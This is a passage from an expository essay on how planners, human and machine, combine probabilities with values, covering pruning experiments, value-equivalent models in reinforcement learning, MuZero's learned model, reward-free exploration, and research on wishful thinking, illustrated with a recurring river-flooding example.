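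The largest gain was 140, and sometimes players could reach it only by first accepting a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on their group. Players who faced losses of 140 could always do equally well by avoiding them, so they did no worse if they ignored whatever came after one. Players in the other groups did do worse if they ignored it. For example, losing 70 and then winning 140 leaves a player 70 ahead, but a player who stops thinking at the loss never notices the gain.

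Huys and colleagues used the players' choices to estimate how likely each person was to stop looking ahead at each step. Stopping was more likely after a large loss than after other moves for 14 of the 15 players in the 70 group, 12 of the 16 in the 100 group and 14 of the 15 in the 140 group. Players stopped about as readily when it cost them money as when it didn't. They gave large losses about 1.4 times the weight of large gains, but the effect remained after allowing for this general dislike of losses.

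Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, found the same tendency in 30 people with depression and 31 without. The groups did not differ in how much they pruned, and the study did not replicate an earlier link between pruning and mild depressive symptoms. After allowing for pruning, the study found that a large gain attracted these players about three times as strongly as a large loss put them off, which makes it even less likely that dislike of losses explains the results. But every large loss was 140, so the study didn't retest whether people prune when doing so leaves them worse off.

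In branch-and-bound, a planner may drop a branch after a loss only if nothing later in the branch could make up for it. The players often dropped branches without checking whether this was true. Their aversion to the loss affected which sequences they considered, but these experiments don't show that it distorted any estimate of probability, because the result of every move was certain. The players who missed a gain that came after a loss were more like a council that never hears about the old dam than like one that underestimates the chance of its failing.

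Before people can compare options, some options have to come to mind, and nobody lists every possible action. The options that do come to mind usually carry what *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* describes as an "evaluative load". In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) studied this in nine experiments with 3,972 US residents. They concluded that people quickly bring a few candidates to mind by using *cached values*, which are stored estimates of how good something has generally been.

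Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, had already proposed that people choose in two stages, and supported this with simulations and eight experiments. People first think of a few options that have been valuable in the past, then consider how each would turn out in the present circumstances. For example, a cook expecting a vegetarian guest might think of roast lamb because it has always been popular, then reject it. The second stage removes the lamb, but it can't add a mushroom pie that the cook made only once and didn't think of in the first stage.

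People also have to decide what to think about next. *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (Mattar and Daw, 2018) proposes a rule for this and simulates an agent that uses it to navigate. The agent ranks its memories of places by multiplying two numbers, *gain* and *need*. Gain is how much more reward the agent would get by rethinking what to do at a place. Need is how often it expects to be there in the future, with sooner visits counting for more.

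**Priority = gain × need**

For example, suppose that rethinking one turn would improve the agent's reward by 2 per visit, but it expects only one visit. Rethinking another turn would improve its reward by only 0.5 per visit, but it expects the equivalent of ten visits. The priorities are 2 and 5, so it should rethink the second turn first. *Exploring replay* explains that an update matters if it changes what the agent would do. Likewise, the value of a flood forecast to the town depended on whether it changed what the town would do.

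Neuroscientists can look for this kind of ranking in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Some of its cells respond when an animal is in particular places. They sometimes also fire in sequence when the animal is somewhere else, as if retracing a route, which is called *replay*. Mattar and Daw argued that their theory accounts for many existing findings about these cells. In people, *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After people learned the result of their choice, replay favoured paths they had visited less often recently, which the researchers interpreted as a way of preserving memories.

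Newer work is also divided. *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* (2026), a preprint about rats searching for food, reports that brain activity represented alternative paths in proportion to their current relative value and predicted the rats' next decisions. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* offers a rival theory, in which replay mainly follows general principles of memory and doesn't need to serve any immediate decision. Experiments in which the paths that animals replayed did not match the ones they preferred support this theory. The new rat results are hard to reconcile with a theory that leaves value out completely. But because the rats' chances of finding food kept changing, a path could become more valuable just by becoming more likely to lead to food. Brain activity that follows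 value in this experiment could therefore reflect probability, desirability or both.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought that feelings help people narrow down their options. His *somatic marker hypothesis* is that people develop bodily reactions to options that have gone well or badly before, and that these reactions steer them when they consider the same options again. The main evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose cards from four decks. Each card from decks A and B wins 100, but occasional losses mean that ten cards lose 250 overall. Each card from decks C and D wins only 50, but ten cards gain 250 overall. According to *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, healthy players in the original studies gradually moved to the good decks, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain,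 kept preferring the bad ones.

Damasio, as quoted in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, believed that healthy brains were "gradually learning to predict a bad outcome" and signalling how bad each deck was before the player turned a card. Such a signal would both predict an outcome and evaluate it. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists several other explanations from critics, including that players may simply work out which decks pay best, and that their feelings may follow their choices instead of guiding them. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes another. A bad deck can seem good at first because its large losses come late, so players have to unlearn their first impression, which patients with this kind of brain damage may find difficult.

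Healthy players don't always choose well either. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which they preferred deck B, where every card wins 100 but one in ten also loses 1,250. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that none of the objections refutes it, and that bodily reactions could support conscious reasoning without replacing it. But the physical evidence is modest. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies that measured sweating before players chose a card, and found a correlation of 0.22 with how well they played. That correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in how well they played, and it doesn't show that the bodily reaction caused the better choices. Few of the studies in the review stated that they had followed standard procedures.

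### Linking values to a search without merging them

A defender of the standard view can accept that values direct a search but deny that they affect the probabilities it produces. This reply depends on the difference between linking probabilities with values and merging them. A planner *links* them if it uses both in a search but records them separately, so that either can change without the other. It *merges* them if it keeps only a combined result.

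In the pruning example, the council could write down that the chance of the prize is at most 2% and that its value is at most 100. If it later learned that the prize might be worth 1,000, it could recalculate the limit as 20 and reopen the branch. The 2% would still stand because the evidence about the chance of winning hadn't changed. If the council had written down only "not worth pursuing", it would have to assess the branch again from the start, and it probably wouldn't realise that it needed to.

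The same distinction appears in psychology. *Models of morality* contrasts *model-based* decisions, which use separate information about where actions lead and how good those outcomes are, with *model-free* decisions, which rely on a stored value for each action. Stored values are quick to use, but they can mislead people when an action that has usually worked well would now turn out badly. The cached values that Morris and colleagues studied are of this kind. A high value for roast lamb doesn't show whether guests nearly always liked it or occasionally adored it. Geffner suggested that some emotions, such as a deer's reaction to a lion, might also be quick summaries of expected reward or penalty.

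In chess, a score that merges probability with desirability can mislead a player even when it was calculated correctly. Players searching for a good move need to compare positions in the middle of a game, and Wellman and Doyle noted that the appropriate measure is the probability of achieving the goal. Suppose one position gives a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing, while another gives a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of a draw. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the positions score 0.5 and 0.65. A player who must win the last game of a match should choose the first position, even though it scores lower. With the separate probabilities, the player could set the value of a draw to zero.

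Linking is practical only if the planner can store its values compactly. Pollock pointed out that ranking every combination of 150 features that matter to the planner could require 2<sup>300</sup> entries. If the planner instead gives each feature a number and usually adds the numbers, it needs only about 300 entries, plus extra ones for combinations whose value isn't the sum, such as ice cream after a pickle. The planner can then change a few numbers without rebuilding its predictions.

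So the reply works for a planner that keeps its values separate from its predictions and estimates each probability from evidence about that outcome. Route-finding with A* is a clear example because a new destination changes the order of the search without changing the length of any road. The reply doesn't apply to choices people make directly from stored values, and it covers only part of the process Morris and colleagues described. People can estimate probabilities separately for the options on their short list, but they have already used merged values to draw up that list.

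Even where the reply works, a planner still has to start valuing outcomes before it has finished forecasting. The council needed to know how much the prize might be worth before it could decide whether to investigate a 2% chance. The planner also has to choose among the plans its search finds, and picking the plan with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high.

Directing a search by values also makes the results less useful for other purposes. The driver who used A* found the way to the hospital after looking up very few roads, but learned almost nothing about the roads beyond the quarry. If the next call comes from the farm out there, the driver will have to search again. Dijkstra's algorithm would have taken more work the first time, but the driver would already know the shortest route to every place within 10 km of the depot.

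## Building a model of the world before the goal is known

A *world model* is whatever a planner uses to predict what follows from an action, such as a road map, a table of flood records or a computer program. Its builder can try to make all of it accurate, so that it will serve any later goal, or concentrate on the parts that matter for the current goal. A model built the second way may be useless for the next goal, as when a driver who has looked up only the roads to the hospital needs to go somewhere else.

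Real models leave out most of the world, so their builders have to choose what to include. With unlimited data and memory they wouldn't have to, because a perfect model serves every goal. Engineers now use the term "world model" for systems ranging from video generators to learned simulators of robots. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that what each one represents can depend on which information is useful for prediction and decisions.

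### A model that is right for the town and wrong for the farm

Suppose a season on the river can be dry, damp or flooded, with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. As before, the town loses 50 in a flood and nothing otherwise. The farm still loses 5 in a flood, but it now grows a crop that rots in wet soil, so it also loses 2 in a damp season. The town uses a rough model that assigns a damp season zero probability.

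| | Dry | Damp | Flooded | Town's expected loss | Farm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Town's model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The town gets the right answer because it loses nothing in a dry or damp season, so it doesn't matter how the model divides the 0.9 between them. The farm's true expected loss is 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1, but the town's model gives 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If a drain costing 0.8 would prevent all the farm's losses, the farm should buy it, but a farmer using the town's model would turn it down.

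Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn to act from rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state of the world, and a *function*, in this setting, gives each state a number, such as how good it would be to end up there. For a policy π and a function *v*, a model lets a planner calculate how good each state *s* is, looking one step ahead:

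***T*<sub>π</sub>*v*(*s*) = average of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′)]**

Here *a* is the action that the policy picks, *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The model supplies the rewards and the chance of each next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions *V* if these calculations always agree:

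***T*<sub>π</sub>*v* = *T̃*<sub>π</sub>*v* for every π in Π and every *v* in *V***

where *T* uses one model and *T̃* the other. The river example has a single policy, which is to build nothing, and a single function, the town's losses. Leaving γ aside, the true chances and the town's model both give 5, so they are value equivalent for the town.

A model can pass this test even when its probabilities are wrong. One with probabilities of 0.75, 0.05 and 0.2 gives the farm the correct expected loss, 0.05 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.1, but puts the chance of a flood at twice its true value. When a planner fits a model to its goal in this way, the planner's values help to determine the model's probabilities as well as direct the search, so nobody should mistake them for forecasts.

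Coarser categories sometimes avoid the problem. The town could write down "flooded, 0.1" and "not flooded, 0.9", which is as short as its present model and entirely true. Regrouping the outcomes this way can't fix the false model for the farm, because that model gives the wrong chance for all three outcomes.

### Why serving more goals takes a truer model

Any model with chances 0.9 − *x*, *x* and 0.1 suits the town, because its flood chance is 0.1. If the same model also has to serve the farm, then 2*x* + 0.5 must equal 1.1, so *x* is 0.3 and the only chances left are the true ones, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

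Grimm and colleagues proved in general that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that are value equivalent to the true model. Only the true model is right for every policy and every function, so if the builder's range of possible models doesn't include it, no model in that range meets that requirement.

They also worked out a limit on how much freedom remains. Take a world with *S* states and *A* actions in which the planner already knows the rewards. Suppose the model has to be right for *m* policies and *k* functions, none of which is just a combination of the others. The number of quantities in the model that can still vary is then at most:

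***S*(*SA* − *mk*)**

With 100 states and 10 actions, a full model contains 99 × 100 × 10 = 99,000 independent chances. Ten policies, each always taking a different action, are enough to represent all policies. Each additional independent function lowers the limit on free quantities by 1,000. Fifty functions leave up to 50,000 quantities free, and a hundred leave none. The limit can be slightly too high because it ignores that chances add up to 1. Because they do, two sets of losses were enough to determine all three chances for the river.

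These results concern functions of every kind, including many that don't correspond to any plan for the goal in hand. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy under one fixed reward. Many different models can pass this test even if it includes every possible policy, and a planner who finds the best policy in any of them has also found a best policy for the real world. For instance, a model of a video game could let the scenery behind the players change in any way, as long as the scenery never affects the score. So requiring a model to serve many goals pushes it towards the truth, which testing it on many plans for one goal needn't do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as correct about value even when it is wrong about the full range of what the planner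 would observe.

The usual way to fit a model is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded data most probable, without regard to goals. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that this can miss a model that would have been exactly right for the planner's purposes. For a simplified version using the river, suppose a hydrologist's model has one adjustable number, the chance of a dry season, and splits the remaining probability equally between damp and flooded.

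| | Dry | Damp | Flooded | Town's expected loss | Farm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Most likely model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Model fitted to the town | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.7 |

With plenty of data, maximum likelihood estimates the chance of a dry season exactly but doubles the town's expected loss. If the price of the flood barrier rose to 6, the town would buy protection that wasn't worth the money. A model that misstates the chance of a dry season would have served the town perfectly. But the farm does slightly better with the maximum likelihood model, which is wrong by 0.3 instead of 0.4. Maximum likelihood compromises among everyone who might use the model, without using any information about who they are.

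The trouble comes entirely from the hydrologist's restricted model. If she could adjust all three chances separately, enough data would lead her to the true ones, which would serve both the town and the farm. The case for fitting a model to a goal is therefore stronger the less the model can represent. Grimm and colleagues found the same pattern when they limited the size of models for simple tasks, such as moving through four connected rooms. Programs that planned with value-equivalent models generally did better than programs that used maximum likelihood, especially when the models were small. But each task kept the same reward throughout, so the tests didn't measure how much worse a specialised model performs when the goal changes.

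A planner that becomes more cautious may need a more detailed model, even if its goals stay the same. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave an example with two actions. One always yields zero reward, and the other yields rewards that vary widely but average zero. A model in which both always yield zero gives the correct average value for every policy, but a planner that dislikes risk can't use it to tell which action to avoid.

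Kastner and colleagues proved that proper value equivalence is guaranteed to be enough only for planners who rank policies by average return. A model that reproduces the full distribution of returns would work for any attitude to risk, but it is generally impractical to learn. Their practical version requires the builder to choose in advance which attitudes to risk the model should support.

### What MuZero's model learned

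MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi and very high scores on Atari video games. It plans by simulating moves in a model it has learned. During training, the program runs the model forward several steps and adjusts it so that its predictions match the rewards that followed, the moves that a search favored, and an estimate of how well the game would go from there. The model doesn't have to predict the next board or picture.

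*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a model can be bad at reconstructing images and still be good for making decisions. A model of a tennis game could also get nearly all of the picture right but be bad for choosing shots because it leaves out the ball.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested what this kind of training produces. They trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual reward. Predictions a step or so ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew as the sequences got longer, even for behaviour the program had practised. The models therefore weren't fully value equivalent even for the policies that produced their training data.

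The errors were also larger for actions that the program was unlikely to take. MuZero normally starts its search from a learned estimate of which moves are good. When He and colleagues removed this estimate, so that the search treated all moves alike, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. They concluded that the estimate saves time and also keeps the search where the model is reliable.

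*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports similar results for two board games and three Atari games. The model became inaccurate over longer sequences, but the program still performed well because planning corrected many of the errors.

None of these experiments gave MuZero a new goal, so they are only indirect evidence of how it would perform with one. Still, a new goal usually requires unfamiliar behaviour, for which the model's predictions were worst. A new goal may also depend on things that never affected the old score, and the training did not directly require the model to represent those.

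### The simplified maps that people use

People also seem to plan with models that leave things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied this with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles, and players moved a dot to a goal. Ho and colleagues assumed that a player plans with a mental map that includes only some of the obstacles, and they scored each possible map:

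**Value of a map = how well its plan works in the real maze − number of obstacles on the map**

Leaving out an obstacle makes planning easier, but a player who leaves out the wrong one will walk into it.

In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The theory predicted much better than chance which of the 84 obstacles people would notice (the effect size was 0.52, which statisticians usually call large). Another experiment tested memory more directly, using obstacles that lay far from the best route but still affected which route was best. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The theory again predicted what they remembered.

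People might remember an obstacle just because it stands out or because they moved past it. To check, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of crumbs along a route somebody else had chosen. The theory still helped predict the planners' memories after accounting for what these two groups remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until players moved the mouse over them, and the theory predicted which ones they chose to reveal.

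People could also notice some obstacles more than others as a side effect of searching promising routes first. Ho and colleagues tested this and other rival explanations with ten alternative predictors, including each obstacle's distance from the start and from the goal. Their own predictor remained significant alongside all ten. For each of nine measures of what people noticed or remembered, removing it worsened the predictions either the most or the second most of all the predictors.

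The scoring rule describes the best map but doesn't explain how people find it. Ho and colleagues' computer calculated a plan for each of the 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible maps of a maze with seven obstacles. That is far more work than planning once with the whole maze, so people must use some shortcut, which Ho and colleagues left for later research to identify. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which extends the theory with examples from driving, notes that earlier studies used simple tasks to keep the experiments tightly controlled.

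The players also had an advantage that MuZero lacks. The goal and the obstacles changed every time, but the players could see the new maze on the screen and make a new map for each goal. A planner loses much less by simplifying if it can go back to the original.

### Learning first and choosing the goal later

Some planners know that they will have many goals but not what those goals will be. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), asked how much such a planner has to learn. Their program explores a world with *S* states and *A* actions in episodes of *H* steps each, without receiving any reward. Someone then gives it a reward function, and it has to find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best possible, with no further exploration. The program that Jin and colleagues designed needs roughly this many episodes, leaving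 out logarithmic factors:

***S*<sup>2</sup>*A* × (a power of *H*) / ε<sup>2</sup>**

After exploring, the program can handle any number of reward functions. There is also a proof that, in the worst case, every method that explores without knowing the reward function needs at least about *S*<sup>2</sup>*AH*<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes. A program that knows its reward function from the start needs a number that grows with *SA* instead, so not knowing the goal multiplies the exploration needed by a factor of *S*, or roughly 100 in a world with 100 states.

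A planner with one known goal needs to estimate only how good the next state will be on average after each action, and the number of observations this takes doesn't depend on how many states there are. The extra factor arises because a planner that might receive any goal needs a good estimate of the whole probability distribution over the *S* possible next states, which takes about *S* times as many observations. The extra observations are easier to justify if the planner has many goals, because exploring afresh for each one would take as much work after about 100 goals.

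A planner using this method can start exploring before it knows what it will want, but it still has to assume some limit on how much any outcome could matter. The program learns little about states that it could hardly ever reach, and it can safely ignore them because Jin and colleagues limited the reward at each step to at most 1. If a planner could face losses like the 2,000 from the failure of the old dam, and wants the same ε, it needs about 2,000<sup>2</sup>, or four million, times as many episodes, because the number of episodes in the formula grows with 1/ε<sup>2</sup>.

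*Successor features*, from a 2017 paper by Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, offer a compromise that takes less computation. They build on the *successor representation*, which Ho and colleagues explain in their methods. For a given policy, the successor representation lists how often the planner should expect to visit each state in the future. The policy's value is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the utility of its state, so a planner with new utilities can revalue an old policy without making new predictions. Successor features do the same with a short list of features in place of every state.

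If nobody builds anything on the river for ten seasons, the expected totals are three damp seasons and one flood. The town multiplies these by 0 and 50 and gets 50. The farm multiplies them by 2 and 5 and gets 11. Both can use the same short record, and so could a mill that suffered only in damp seasons. The record wouldn't help anyone who cares about the herons, because herons aren't one of its features.

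The record also assumes that nothing new is built in the environment. A planner can keep a separate record for each policy it has learned and, when a new goal arrives, choose at every step the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. If the records are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, but a policy the planner never stored may be better.

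General planners may have to learn a great deal about the world whether or not anyone designs them to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that accept goals made up of several steps. Suppose that, for every goal with up to *n* steps, an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues proved that someone who sees only the agent's choices can work out the chance *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

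**√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))**

The method is a little like offering bets. Suppose an action produces a certain result 10% of the time, and the agent will take that action 100 times. A researcher gives the agent the goal of either pressing the left button and then getting the result at most *k* times, or pressing the right button and then getting it more than *k* times. A good agent presses the button for the more probable outcome. As the researcher raises *k* from zero, the agent should switch from right to left when *k* is close to 10, from which the researcher can infer that the action produces the result about 10% of the time.

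If an agent comes within 10% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 steps, its estimate of a true 10% chance can be off by at most 4.5 percentage points. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true chance is 0.5%, like the chance that the old dam fails, the estimate could be off by about one percentage point, twice the chance itself, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still treat the dam as perfectly safe.

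Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the error in the recovered model fell at about the rate the theorem predicts, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The team also proved that nobody can recover any part of such a model from the choices of an agent that has only next-step goals, even if it achieves them perfectly.

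The original theorem applied only to agents that can see the whole state of the world and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions and showed that a much narrower range of goals is enough.

These theorems are consistent with the results on value equivalence. A planner with one goal can do well with a false model, but a planner that does well at enough different goals must have information equivalent to a fairly accurate model. The theorems don't show that it uses this information to plan, or that it learned about the world before it had any goals. It could have learned the same information by working on one goal after another.

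### The cost of being able to change goals

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished two versions of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. *Orthogonality in design* means that engineers could build a capable system for any goal, while *orthogonality at runtime* means that a system can switch between arbitrary goals while it is operating. For example, engineers could train a copy of MuZero to lose at chess, but He and colleagues' experiments suggest that a copy trained to win would be poor at planning how to lose.

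Millidge argued that a system can switch goals freely only if its world model, planner and reward function are separate parts, so that replacing one leaves the others unchanged. But such a system has to learn and store information that is useless for its present goal in case a later goal needs it, and it has to work out plans afresh where a specialised system would use a stored answer. He therefore expected most systems to fall between complete flexibility and complete specialisation, and thought that people do too.

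Readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so the resources flexibility requires don't count against it. That is fair, but a planner with limited resources still has to decide how much flexibility to build in. Another reader suggested that large models trained on broad data have a limited kind of flexibility, because they can pursue any goal that was plausible given their training, which roughly means any goal a person might have. Such a model only has to serve goals of that kind, so Grimm and colleagues' results imply that it may remain wrong about anything that doesn't affect those goals.

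Researchers are still trying different ways to use a world model with an agent. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), programs that act through language had no general-purpose model of their environments. The paper presents a language model trained to simulate these environments, and explores both keeping it separate from the agent and training a single system to simulate the environment and act in it.

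A better river gauge may be the cheapest protection against a change of goal. A hydrologist who records only whether the river flooded can never tell the farm how many seasons were damp. If she records the height of the water every day, she can give the town its simple model now and build another when the farm asks. But she couldn't tell someone how salty the water had been unless she had guessed years earlier that somebody might want to know, and measured it.

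## Keeping hopes and fears out of probability estimates

A planner with good records and a detailed model can still get a probability wrong because of what it wants. People may believe what they hope or fear. A planner that picks the best-looking of many plans will tend to choose one whose estimate is too high, even without wishful thinking. Grading forecasts by how much the outcome mattered may also give forecasters a reason to report a number they don't believe.

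### Wishful predictions and realistic probabilities

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, pointed out that figures like these don't show that desires affect forecasts. What voters know about a candidate may shape both their preference and their prediction, and some voters may come to prefer whoever they expect to win.

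To test whether a desire changes a forecast, an experimenter has to vary the desire and keep everything else the same. Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of experiments that did this. They left out cases where people could influence the result, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and is right to expect a better result.

Many of the experiments followed a design from 1951, in which children drew cards from packs and knew what share of each pack were picture cards. A picture card won a point in some packs and lost one in others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, but none did if it would lose one. When another researcher repeated this with undergraduates, the difference was much smaller. Across all the packs, they expected a picture card 61% of the time when it would win a point and 48% of the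 time when it would lose one.

In 12 samples of adults playing games of chance, Krizan and Windschitl found that the odds of predicting an outcome were on average 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. For example, if 40% of people predicted a card that would cost them money, about 60% would predict the same card if it won them money.

The effect disappeared when experimenters asked how likely the outcome was. Across nine samples totaling 286 people, people rated desirable outcomes only 0.01 standard deviations more likely than undesirable ones. Someone drawing from a pack in which half the cards are winners may well predict a win, but will usually still put the chance at 50%.

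In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu had already doubted how strong wishful thinking was. In four of the experiments that Krizan and Windschitl took from their work, people judged the chance that a random draw would produce a certain colour. They stood to win money if it did, and the most accurate judge won a prize. None of the four showed a significant tendency to overestimate the chance of the desired colour, and in two the estimates leaned the other way.

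Bar-Hillel and Budescu also tried questions less like games of chance. They asked people to estimate the chances of each side in imaginary contests, such as two firms bidding for the same contract. Imagining that they owned shares in one firm made no difference to people's estimates. Promising them a ticket for a $75 lottery if a particular side won raised their estimates by only about 0.15 standard deviations. They found no effect when they tied a similar ticket to movements in the Dow Jones index, although a $20 prize for accuracy may have suppressed one.

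Krizan and Windschitl could combine five experiments of this more realistic kind. The average effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the results varied widely. In two dart-throwing contests, people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. But in a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones. If desire simply raised estimates, it should have raised them in both easy and hard categories.

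People's wishes may affect their predictions more than their probability estimates because predictions often involve a guess. If half the cards in a pack are winners, predicting a win is as accurate as predicting a loss, so people can predict the outcome they want without losing accuracy. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl et al., 2010) reported five experiments that supported this explanation, called *biased guessing*. This gives planners a reason to ask forecasters for a probability instead of a yes or no. A hydrologist's hopes may lead her to say "it won't flood", but they are less likely to affect a probability that she can calculate from good records.

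### Threats that people fail to see

Most experiments on wishful thinking have offered people something they would like. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) threatened participants with something unpleasant. Participants had to say which of two patterns was on a screen, such as stripes tilting left or right. They knew in advance which pattern carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or losing money, whatever they answered. Correct answers could earn them a bonus, so their best strategy was to report what they saw. But people who wanted to worry less had a reason to believe they had seen the safe pattern.

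| Participants | Threat | Task | Drop in accuracy on threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Electric shock | Judge one set of tilted stripes | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Judge one set of tilted stripes | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Loss of £1 | Judge a sequence of eight sets | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Loss of £1 | Judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 8.5 points |

Across the four experiments, people identified 78.1% of safe patterns correctly but only 69.8% of threatening ones. The difference was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. A fifth experiment, with 600 people, described the same kind of payment as either a loss or a gain. People again showed wishful thinking about losses but were pessimistic about gains. This may be why earlier experiments, which mostly offered prizes, found little wishful thinking.

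Biased guessing doesn't explain these results well. In the experiment with shocks, participants also stated how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewarded reporting their true belief. Their stated beliefs shifted about as much as their answers did. Whether anxiety caused the wishful thinking is less clear. People who reported more anxiety showed more wishful thinking, but raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious without significantly increasing the effect.

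Engelmann and colleagues also tested whether money could correct the bias, by making the bonus for accuracy up to 200 times as large. This made no significant difference in the first three experiments, where trying harder did little to improve accuracy. In the experiment with dots, people had up to 40 seconds and could count them. A larger bonus reduced wishful thinking there, specifically among people who responded by working harder and became more accurate. A bonus for the council's hydrologist is therefore more likely to help if extra effort would get her better evidence, for instance from searching the archives for old floods.

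Experience may not be enough to correct the bias either. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) found that American football fans remained too optimistic about their teams throughout a season, despite seeing weekly results and being rewarded for accuracy. A planner could instead record each forecaster's errors and adjust for them. Engelmann and colleagues' results give this some support, because people who showed more wishful thinking in one half of an experiment tended to show more in the other half, with a correlation of about 0.5.

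Fear can also make an outcome seem more likely. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed participants a display that made the probability of an event plain. The participants judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were more neutral. This appears to contradict the results from Engelmann and colleagues, but Engelmann's participants could not prevent a shock. A high estimate may be useful as a warning when someone can act to prevent a disaster, while a low one at least offers some comfort when nobody can.

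Harris and colleagues proposed that people were responding to the different consequences of overestimating and underestimating. If underestimating a deadly risk would do more harm than overestimating it, people may give a higher estimate to be safe, without necessarily thinking the outcome is more likely because it is severe. A council could guard against this problem by asking its hydrologist for the probability first and deciding separately how large a safety margin it wants.

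*Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, is more pessimistic. It argues that people's values and beliefs are entangled by default, and that separating them takes effort and works only in limited areas. For example, people who like their own idea for a new tool may find it hard to judge a colleague's criticism of it. The essay offers no experiments. People's accurate estimates in card games suggest that separation is sometimes easy, but the results with dots fit the claim that it can take effort.

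### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

Suppose the council is considering ten plans for the river, all of which are really worth 0. Ten engineers estimate their value, one plan each. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 1, so some are too high and others too low. If the council picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 1.54, according to Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*

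A simpler case shows where the error comes from. Suppose there are only two plans, both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Both estimates will be too low a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the council will pick a plan with an estimate of 1. The average estimate for the chosen plan is therefore 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, instead of 0.

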